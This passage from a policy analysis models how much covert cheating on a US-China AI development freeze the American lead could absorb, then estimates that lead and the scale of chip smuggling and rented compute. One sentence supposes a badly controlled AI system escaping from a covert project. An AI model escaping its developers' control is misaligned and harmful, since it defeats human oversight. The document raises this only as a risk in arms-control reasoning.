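If the agreement holds the leader still, every month of covert progress comes out of the lead. Cheating is then tolerable only while

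r × (D + R) < L.

With L = 12 and D + R = 36 months again, a covert project running at one fifth of the normal pace (r = 0.2) gains 7.2 months and is still behind. At half the normal pace (r = 0.5), it gains 18 months and ends up six months ahead. It breaks even at one third of the normal pace (12 ÷ 36).

| Speed of covert project (r) | Gain after 12 months | Gain after 36 months | Gain after 60 months |
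|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 18 | 30 |

Detection is unnecessary if the agreement is short enough. At r = 0.2, a 12-month lead lasts five years, so a four-year freeze would be safe on these assumptions even if nobody ever found the covert project. A ten-year freeze, the same length as New START's term, would need either r to stay below 0.1 or a way to find the project before the freeze ended.

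Agreements that only slow the leader fall in between. If the leader continues at a quarter of the normal pace, a covert project at half the normal pace (r = 0.5) gains 0.25 months on the leader every month, or nine months in three years, so a 12-month lead is enough. The lead lasts longest under agreements that restrain the leader least and runs out fastest under a full freeze, the agreement that people most worried about AI would want.

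The lead also has to exist when the agreement starts. If the United States signed a freeze after using half of a 12-month lead for safety work, even the slow covert project in the example would overtake it, since the project's 7.2 months of progress would exceed the six months of lead remaining.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that r stays constant. A covert project might find better algorithms or use its own models to speed up its research. If r rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over three years, its average would be 0.5 and the project would gain 18 months instead of 7.2. For most of the first year, the project would look much like the harmless case. Daley also notes that models can gain abilities from more computation when they run, without further training, so a monitor that counts only training could miss part of the progress.

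### When the danger is a fixed level of capability

Some abilities may be dangerous in a rival's hands however far ahead the leader is. Ford makes this argument about nuclear weapons. If China had 200 to 300 warheads, as he assumed in 2009, secretly adding 30 would not have upset the balance. But in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a single hidden one would matter immediately, so a verifier would have to catch almost every violation.

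For AI, the relevant distance is then K, the months of normal progress between the rival and the dangerous level. Cheating is tolerable if r × (D + R) < K, regardless of the size of the lead. Suppose the leader has already passed the dangerous level and the rival is six months short of it. The slow covert project from the example gains 7.2 months, which takes the rival past the dangerous level while it is still 4.8 months behind the leader.

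Under a freeze, this is a problem only if the leader has already passed the dangerous level. Otherwise, the cheater must close the whole lead before reaching that level, so the lead provides protection. An agreement that lets development continue lacks this safeguard. If the dangerous level is 15 months beyond the rival's starting point, a covert project at r = 0.5 reaches it after 30 months. By then the leader's 12-month lead has grown to 27 months, so officials tracking the lead would have seen it improve the whole time.

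Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would let smaller, better-hidden projects reach them.

How much this weakens the argument depends on the danger. A lead helps against a model that finds flaws in software, as long as defenders use the lead to fix the flaws first, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview. But if a badly controlled AI system escapes from the covert project, it is hard to see how owning a better system a year earlier would help, unless that system could contain the escaped one.

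The Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke the Biological Weapons Convention, is a discouraging precedent because American strength in other weapons did not make the violation tolerable. The Senate report on New START concluded that the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks.

### When the agreement lets the rival catch up

Many arms control treaties set equal limits, as New START did. An AI agreement might do the same, letting each country develop up to a common cap. If the cap is near the leader's current level, the other country can catch up without violating the agreement. At half the normal pace, China would close a 12-month gap in two years.

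After that, L is zero, and no covert project that makes progress can meet the condition for tolerable cheating. At r = 0.2 and D + R = 36, the cheater would be 7.2 months ahead when the response began. If the leader then resumed at the normal pace and the cheater continued at its old pace, the leader would need another nine months to catch up. At r = 0.5, it would need three years. These figures probably underestimate the catch-up time, because a cheater has no reason to keep its project small once it has been exposed.

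A lead could still cover the early years of such an agreement while the two countries built better verification. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop monitoring devices for chips, and another four years before enough chips contain them. On that estimate, this would take at least five and a half years, but in the example the lead is gone after two.

The compute lead might survive a capped agreement. If the chip controls stayed in force, the United States would reach the cap with many more chips than China, and it could resume development faster if the agreement broke down. American missiles under New START are a close parallel. They carried fewer warheads than they had room for, so the United States could quickly add more, while Russia would have had to build new missiles. The Senate committee thought this spare capacity lowered what Russia could expect to gain by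 cheating. In a capped agreement, the chip controls would protect the United States mainly by shortening R, and only if it kept its spare chips ready and was willing to use them.

Without that ability, a common cap comes close to what the Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* considers the worst kind of treaty. It would tightly restrict the United States, be hard to verify, and leave little means of taking back a violator's gains.

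The two governments could avoid the problem by agreeing on unequal caps that preserved the American lead. But China would then have to accept a permanently lower limit on its own AI, and it is hard to see why it would.

### When the leader expects to stay ahead for good

A country that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley's agreement depends on neither side being sure of such a monopoly. It assumes that both governments expect development to continue, fear surprise more than they value secrecy, and do not think a small lead will turn into permanent dominance. If a large lead did give a decisive and durable advantage, he writes, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would not, because monitoring would weaken its advantage.

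Scher and Thiergart make a related argument from a safety perspective. They suggest that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if chip controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead. The US government could then control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, without worrying that someone else was building it. On this view, nobody would have to decide how much cheating to tolerate, because the lead would take the place of an agreement.

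The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the lead as a margin. In the model, a larger lead, L, always makes cheating more tolerable, but it also makes a monopoly look more likely.

A leading country might still want an agreement, because it doubts that its advantage will last or fears its own AI systems enough to want everyone to slow down. Scher and Thiergart's alternative also works only while the lead lasts, which is why they limit it to the short term. But a government that is confident in its lead sees no need to sign, and it is most likely to change its mind when the rival starts to catch up. By then, its lead might have shrunk from 12 months to four. If detection and response took three years, a four-month lead would make a freeze safe only against covert projects running at less than a ninth of the normal pace.

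## How large the American lead is

Most measurements of the American lead are shorter than the 12 months used in those examples. During 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American models on general tests, even though the United States had about seven times as much compute.

### Seven times as much compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the United States has 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 and China has about 10 percent. The group uses customs records and data on domestic chip production, so China's share includes Huawei's output. Older estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave 77 and 12 percent, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave 75 and 15 percent for 2024. The American lead has stayed between about five to one and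 seven to one, and the differences in method are large enough to explain that variation.

The American lead is larger in a comparison of single sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had 81,000 H100e in August 2026, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Analysts used satellite images to work out when each building opened, looking for signs such as the blur of spinning fans on the cooling towers. They then estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, and its compute from that power and the efficiency of the Ascend chips that Huawei had available. They expect the site to have 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

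This method works only for sites that someone has found. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles from 2026, tried to estimate the national total in two ways. One article counted chips by how Chinese companies got them:

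| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the article takes as the world's supply. Chips inside China account for 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's share. Most of the difference between 10 and 14 percent is therefore compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a map of chip locations would not show. The match does not independently confirm Epoch AI's figure, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

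The companion ChinaTalk article (which quotes the supply figure as 2.7 million) also arrived at about 2.8 million, working from the computing that China's AI systems do. It estimated that chatbots, business software, video recommendations, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If chips serving users are busy 55 percent of the time, as the article assumed, this work needs about 431,000 H100e. Training adds 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. The article then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or between jobs, and so divided the total by 0.2.

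The agreement between the two articles is weaker evidence than it looks. The last step multiplies 558,000 chips by five, based on a rough guess of 20 percent, and a guess of 30 or 10 percent would have given 1.9 or 5.6 million. The method also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing only the busy chips by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million. The supply count is probably the better guide, although its largest item, remote access, is also one of its least certain.

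China's usable training compute is probably lower than these totals of rated speed suggest. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute on that measure, but Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### Why the lead shrinks on the way to capability

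Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a country with one seventh of the leader's compute needs just over two years to reach the leader's present level. Chinese models are not about two years behind American ones, as they would be if capability depended on national compute alone.

One reason is that training uses only a small part of a country's compute. ChinaTalk's figure of 128,000 H100e for training is less than 5 percent of its total for China. RAND compares compute to factory equipment: a company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product but cannot make as many copies or try as many new designs. Horinger alone has about 40 times the compute of the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3.

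American developers also use far more compute in training than they need to match a Chinese model. According to data from Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in training, about 120 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released four months later. Grok 4 scored 147 and Kimi scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale and accounts for their difficulty. Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so two points is less than two months of progress. The figure for Grok 4's training is speculative, but even if it is far off, the model gained very little for the extra compute.

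The size of the American lead also depends on how concentrated each country's compute is. The AI Futures Project pointed out that America's compute is divided among many companies. It estimated that Google, which had the most, held about 15 percent of the world's supply, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China put two thirds of its 15 percent into one national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, against perhaps 15 to 20 percent for the largest American one. The fivefold national lead would shrink to at most about two to one between the leading projects. On this basis, the group's scenario puts China three to six months behind.

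China had not concentrated its compute in this way when the group wrote, so concentration is more useful for predicting what China could do than for explaining the gap so far. It matters especially for an AI agreement, because a government that wanted to cheat could assign chips to a single covert project and leave its ordinary companies short. The project might not need American chips, either. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

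Training methods also spread quickly. Companies publish papers, hire one another's researchers and study one another's models. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why the big developers in both countries have stayed within about a year of each other. When an American company runs thousands of experiments to discover a method, a Chinese developer that learns the method can skip most of them.

### Copying models through distillation

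Distillation goes further than copying methods. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the chunks of text that models process. By comparison, one stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 model used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

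Developers can also use a stronger model to clean their data or to grade their own model's answers during training. All of this work runs on American computers, so Chinese companies have more of their own compute left for other things.

How much distillation shortens the gap is unknown. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied outputs, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models score closer to American ones in coding than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would Chinese companies caring more about coding.

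By September 2026, federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a practice called distillation. American companies that compete with the accused firms supplied much of the evidence. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a "widely accepted industry technique". In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that analysts did not think distillation was the only explanation for the narrowing gap and pointed to Chinese efficiency.

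Distillation is more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because the model being copied has to exist first. It also requires access to that model, so if American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would lose this source of progress, and the American lead might grow even if neither country's compute changed.

### What China loses by having less compute

RAND argued that the real American advantage is using AI on a large scale. If AI systems do the work of employees, the country with more chips can run more of them, and its researchers can try more ideas at once. RAND spoke of ten times as many AI workers, but its own shares of 77 and 12 percent imply a little over six times.

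Its forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025 was premature, since every model that led Epoch AI's index up to the end of that year was American. Its argument about deployment has held up better. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July 2026 because it was short of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of Hong Kong press coverage. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices and fewer paying customers could explain much of the gap.

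Even if China trained an equally good model, the United States could therefore still run more copies of its own, for longer and on more problems. This advantage would help in an economic contest or a long war, but much less against a danger that requires only a few copies, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the same model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, four to seven months behind. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months. In September,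 a report from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers said that the gap had closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The measured gap depends heavily on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

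News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. These figures are hard to use here because when the best models are close to a test's maximum score, a few percentage points can represent many months of work.

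All the estimates for K3 so far measure how long ago American models were as good as K3 is now. Scaling01 distinguishes this backward gap from the forward gap, which is the time China will need to match today's best American model. The two differ when the leader has just made a big jump. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match its general ability between December 2026 and March 2027, a forward gap of about 8.6 to 11 months. The forward gap is the better measure of the lead for a freeze on AI development, because it is the time a cheater would need to reach the level where the leader has stopped.

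China seems to have caught up faster in one important area, hacking. In July, tests by the British and American institutes still showed a wide gap. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But in September an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model released five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, concluded from this that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

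The five-month figure may understate China's lag, because it comes from one company's comparison on one kind of task. It is still the most useful measurement for the earlier argument about defenders, because companies with early access to Mythos Preview had about five months to fix their software before a similar Chinese tool was free to download.

The American lead is longer than these comparisons suggest because they leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and about three and a half months before the public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability. A comparison with Fable 5 would therefore have understated Anthropic's position by more than three months. Scaling01 believed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training their next models, including GPT-6, which OpenAI has since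 released. Chinese companies presumably hold back some models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for longer, which could add another month to the real gap.

It is unclear whether the lead is growing. CAISI's spring report described a widening gap, but The Decoder, a German technology site, suspected CAISI of a political agenda and pointed to independent measurements that showed a roughly constant gap. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese developers.

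A reasonable estimate of the American lead is four to eight months for released models, and perhaps one to three months more if unreleased ones count. This is a thin margin for a freeze. The slow covert project in the earlier example gained 7.2 months before the response stopped it, which would be enough to overtake a leader six months ahead and almost catch one eight months ahead.

### How much of the lead comes from the controls

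China would probably trail the United States in AI even if Washington had never restricted chip exports. Private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese companies to both export controls and a lack of capital. Even Alibaba, one of the largest of these companies, plans to invest only about $53 billion over three years.

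The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spend about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. Together these estimates imply that the United States has roughly 6.4 times as much compute. Without the controls, the same spending would have given it four times as much. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, the lead is about 24 months of growth with the controls and 18 without them, so the controls account for about a quarter of it. If they also account for a quarter of the four-to-eight-month capability gap, they add one or two months to it.

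But Chinese companies might spend much more if they could buy the chips they wanted. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the United States would add ten times as much compute as China, but only about twice as much if the United States also allowed sales of better chips to China. By the same conversion, these ratios equal 30 months and nine months, so the controls would account for 70 percent of the lead, or about three to six months.

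The controls have therefore plausibly added one to six months to the American lead, though both ends of that range depend on the doubtful assumption that capability rises in fixed proportion to compute. The Council on Foreign Relations has warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028. That many chips would also more than double ChinaTalk's total for China, so the controls could matter more in future than they have so far.

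The history of the gap does little to narrow this range. If the controls were the main cause of the lead, it should have grown as the United States tightened them. The lead averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025 and has been about the same or slightly shorter since. Compute may matter less than officials thought, or, as Anthropic believes, loopholes and distillation may have made up the difference. CNAS thinks Chinese companies turned to distillation partly to get around the chip shortage. If so, the controls caused some of the copying that now limits their effect.

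Restricting chips also takes time to weaken models, because chips keep working for years. Some of the models in these comparisons come from companies that stocked up on chips before the rules became strict. There is no country with China's talent and money, but without the controls, to compare China with.

How much of the American lead comes from the export controls matters in a negotiation. If the controls account for only a month or two, the United States could offer China easier access to chips in return for limits on AI and lose little of its margin. If they account for six months, the same offer could use up most of the margin before anyone had cheated.

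## How much evasion of the controls went undetected

Chip smuggling is the best available record of covert gains, because smugglers try to hide their shipments and outsiders have since tried to count them. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100e of compute into China, and more than half of it had left no public trace. The 660,000 figure is the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies were also renting a great deal of restricted compute in foreign data centres, but this was mostly lawful and needs a separate count.

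### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China with two models, one starting from chips that went missing outside China and the other from chips on sale inside it. The two models should give roughly the same total, because nearly every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a Chinese user.

The diversion model begins with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90 percent of that compute comes from two cases, one involving the American server maker Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e).

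Some allegations are false and some diverted chips never arrive, so Epoch AI discounts the list. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did, and that the reports in general are about 80 percent accurate. It then divides the result by the share of all smuggling that it estimates investigators and journalists have found. It puts this detection rate at about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60).

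The estimated total depends heavily on the detection rate, as a rough calculation using midpoints for the uncertain inputs shows. Counting three quarters of the Super Micro compute, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest gives 191,000 H100e, which falls to 153,000 after adjusting for 80 percent accuracy. The total is then 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 612,000 at 25 percent and 191,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

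Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, at 33 percent. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who identifies a repeat offender can go back through the earlier transactions. That reasoning is sound, but American investigators have less access to the books of a reseller in Southeast Asia than to those of an American company, so the true rate for chips could well be lower.

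The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and, according to the *Financial Times*, over $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally. Because some buyers import chips without a dealer, Epoch AI assumed dealers handle 82 percent of the trade and scaled up the total accordingly. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

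Epoch AI then averages the two models, with more weight on the diversion cases, to reach 660,000. The combined interval is narrower than either model's, and probably too narrow. Averaging narrows a range when the errors are independent, but both models depend on what a fairly small number of reporters and prosecutors happened to investigate.

Subtracting every known case from 660,000 leaves about 380,000 H100e undetected. Applying the 25 percent detection rate instead gives about 500,000. Both figures reflect only public knowledge, and the US government may know more. For example, in the Super Micro case, BIS had stopped shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors made any allegation public.

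### How the other estimates compare

The first serious estimate, from CNAS (2025), was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk added 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the 140,000 to get the 452,000 in its count of China's compute.

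Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, although Epoch AI assumes only 23 percent more chips. The rest of the difference comes from the types of chips smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents.

The three estimates fall within one another's ranges, but they are not independent. Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's result directly. The estimates are also very sensitive to single events. The news about Super Micro raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

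Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but with a gap this large for one country, a total of several hundred thousand smuggled H100e is easy to believe.

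### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Grunewald (2026) in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Late that year Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips it found in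 those warehouses.

Other evidence makes the audit hard to rely on. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also told officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did. Without an accurate count of the chips a company bought, an auditor cannot tell how many are missing. Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Malaysian records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November.

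The count of 136,000 chips may still change. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A few weeks later, International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026) relayed a report that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, nearly three times the value of the imports that Bloomberg traced. The contracts don't show how many chips were delivered, but the total may be higher than 136,000.

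This dispute has a large effect on the national estimate because the diversion model scales up the number of detected chips to allow for undetected ones. The 50,000 missing chips add 355,000 H100e to the midpoint calculation above (111,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25) if they all reached China, and nothing if Nvidia found them all. An audit of a single company could therefore change the result by more than half of Epoch AI's median.

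### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, a front company ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction. The prosecutors give specifics for only $510 million worth, which they allege reached China in April and May 2025. But they also allege that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. The prosecutors have to prove these allegations in court.

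The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Grunewald points out that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Super Micro or BIS could have noticed the mismatch before the servers left the factory.

The indictment came roughly ten months after the spring 2025 shipments. BIS acted sooner by holding shipments. In terms of the earlier model, the hold stopped further gains but did not reverse those from servers already in China.

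### Higher estimates in late 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, believes the total is much larger. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), it estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100, that is 1.5 million H100e. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, and at the ratio of the Super Micro servers the total would be up to 2.1 million. Both figures are near or above the top of Epoch AI's range, though they also include chips that arrived in 2026.

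SemiAnalysis bases this partly on private sources, but it also cites trade statistics. China records imported servers by where they were made, while Taiwan records exported servers by where they are sent. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

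Ordinary servers, which need no licence, account for some of this trade. But the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia jumped to between $350,000 and $450,000 in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At Super Micro's prices, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates for the previous two years combined. Licensed sales explain little of it, because Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the government allowed them.

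The $11 billion figure is easier to accept than the 1.5 gigawatt figure because anyone can look up the trade statistics behind it, while SemiAnalysis keeps much of its other data for paying subscribers.

Grunewald also cites a report in The Information about Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. Two people who know her said that she helped Chinese companies move about 240,000 banned chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more chips than in all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. The claim needs better evidence than the word of two unnamed people, and some of the chips may be ones that Megaspeed bought. If true, the claim supports Epoch AI's assumption that the known cases were a minority.

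Seizures have been tiny by comparison. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), or about 0.1% of $11 billion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. It thinks this almost certainly understates the volume, because the search covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

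Whether large-scale smuggling happens is no longer in dispute. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that Nvidia's systems were too big to smuggle easily, Fortune reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he maintained that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

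Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not say in his testimony how many chips had been smuggled. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established, and writes that Huang "could not, or would not" provide it. Nvidia has better sales records than any outside analyst, so if it does not know the number, public estimates are unlikely to become precise soon.

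### Chips that China rents abroad

Remote access to chips abroad probably gives China more compute than smuggling does. ChinaTalk's central estimate for remote access is about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. The largest known site is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That doubt seems too cautious, since a company can keep a whole training run inside one foreign data centre.

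*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e for the US compute that China rents through the cloud. The upper figure is a ceiling based on what the big American cloud companies own, after allowing for American AI developers' use, and is not evidence that China rents close to that much. The cloud companies presumably know more, but they do not publish the figure. In August 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that an American agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rent chips overseas.

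Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's figures give a total of 52 percent, with 16 percent from smuggled chips and 36 percent from rented ones. Most renting was lawful until the November 2026 rule restricted it, so counting the full half as evasion exaggerates the amount about threefold.

Chips that Chinese companies rent can still erode the American lead, and the US government did not know how many there were. But a new rule can cut off access to rented chips, unlike smuggled chips that a company already has.

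### A third of China's compute, 3 percent of the world's

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute but only about 3 percent of the world's. This implies totals of about 2 million H100 equivalents in China and 22 million worldwide. Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.3 million, or 6 percent of the world's compute instead of 9 percent.

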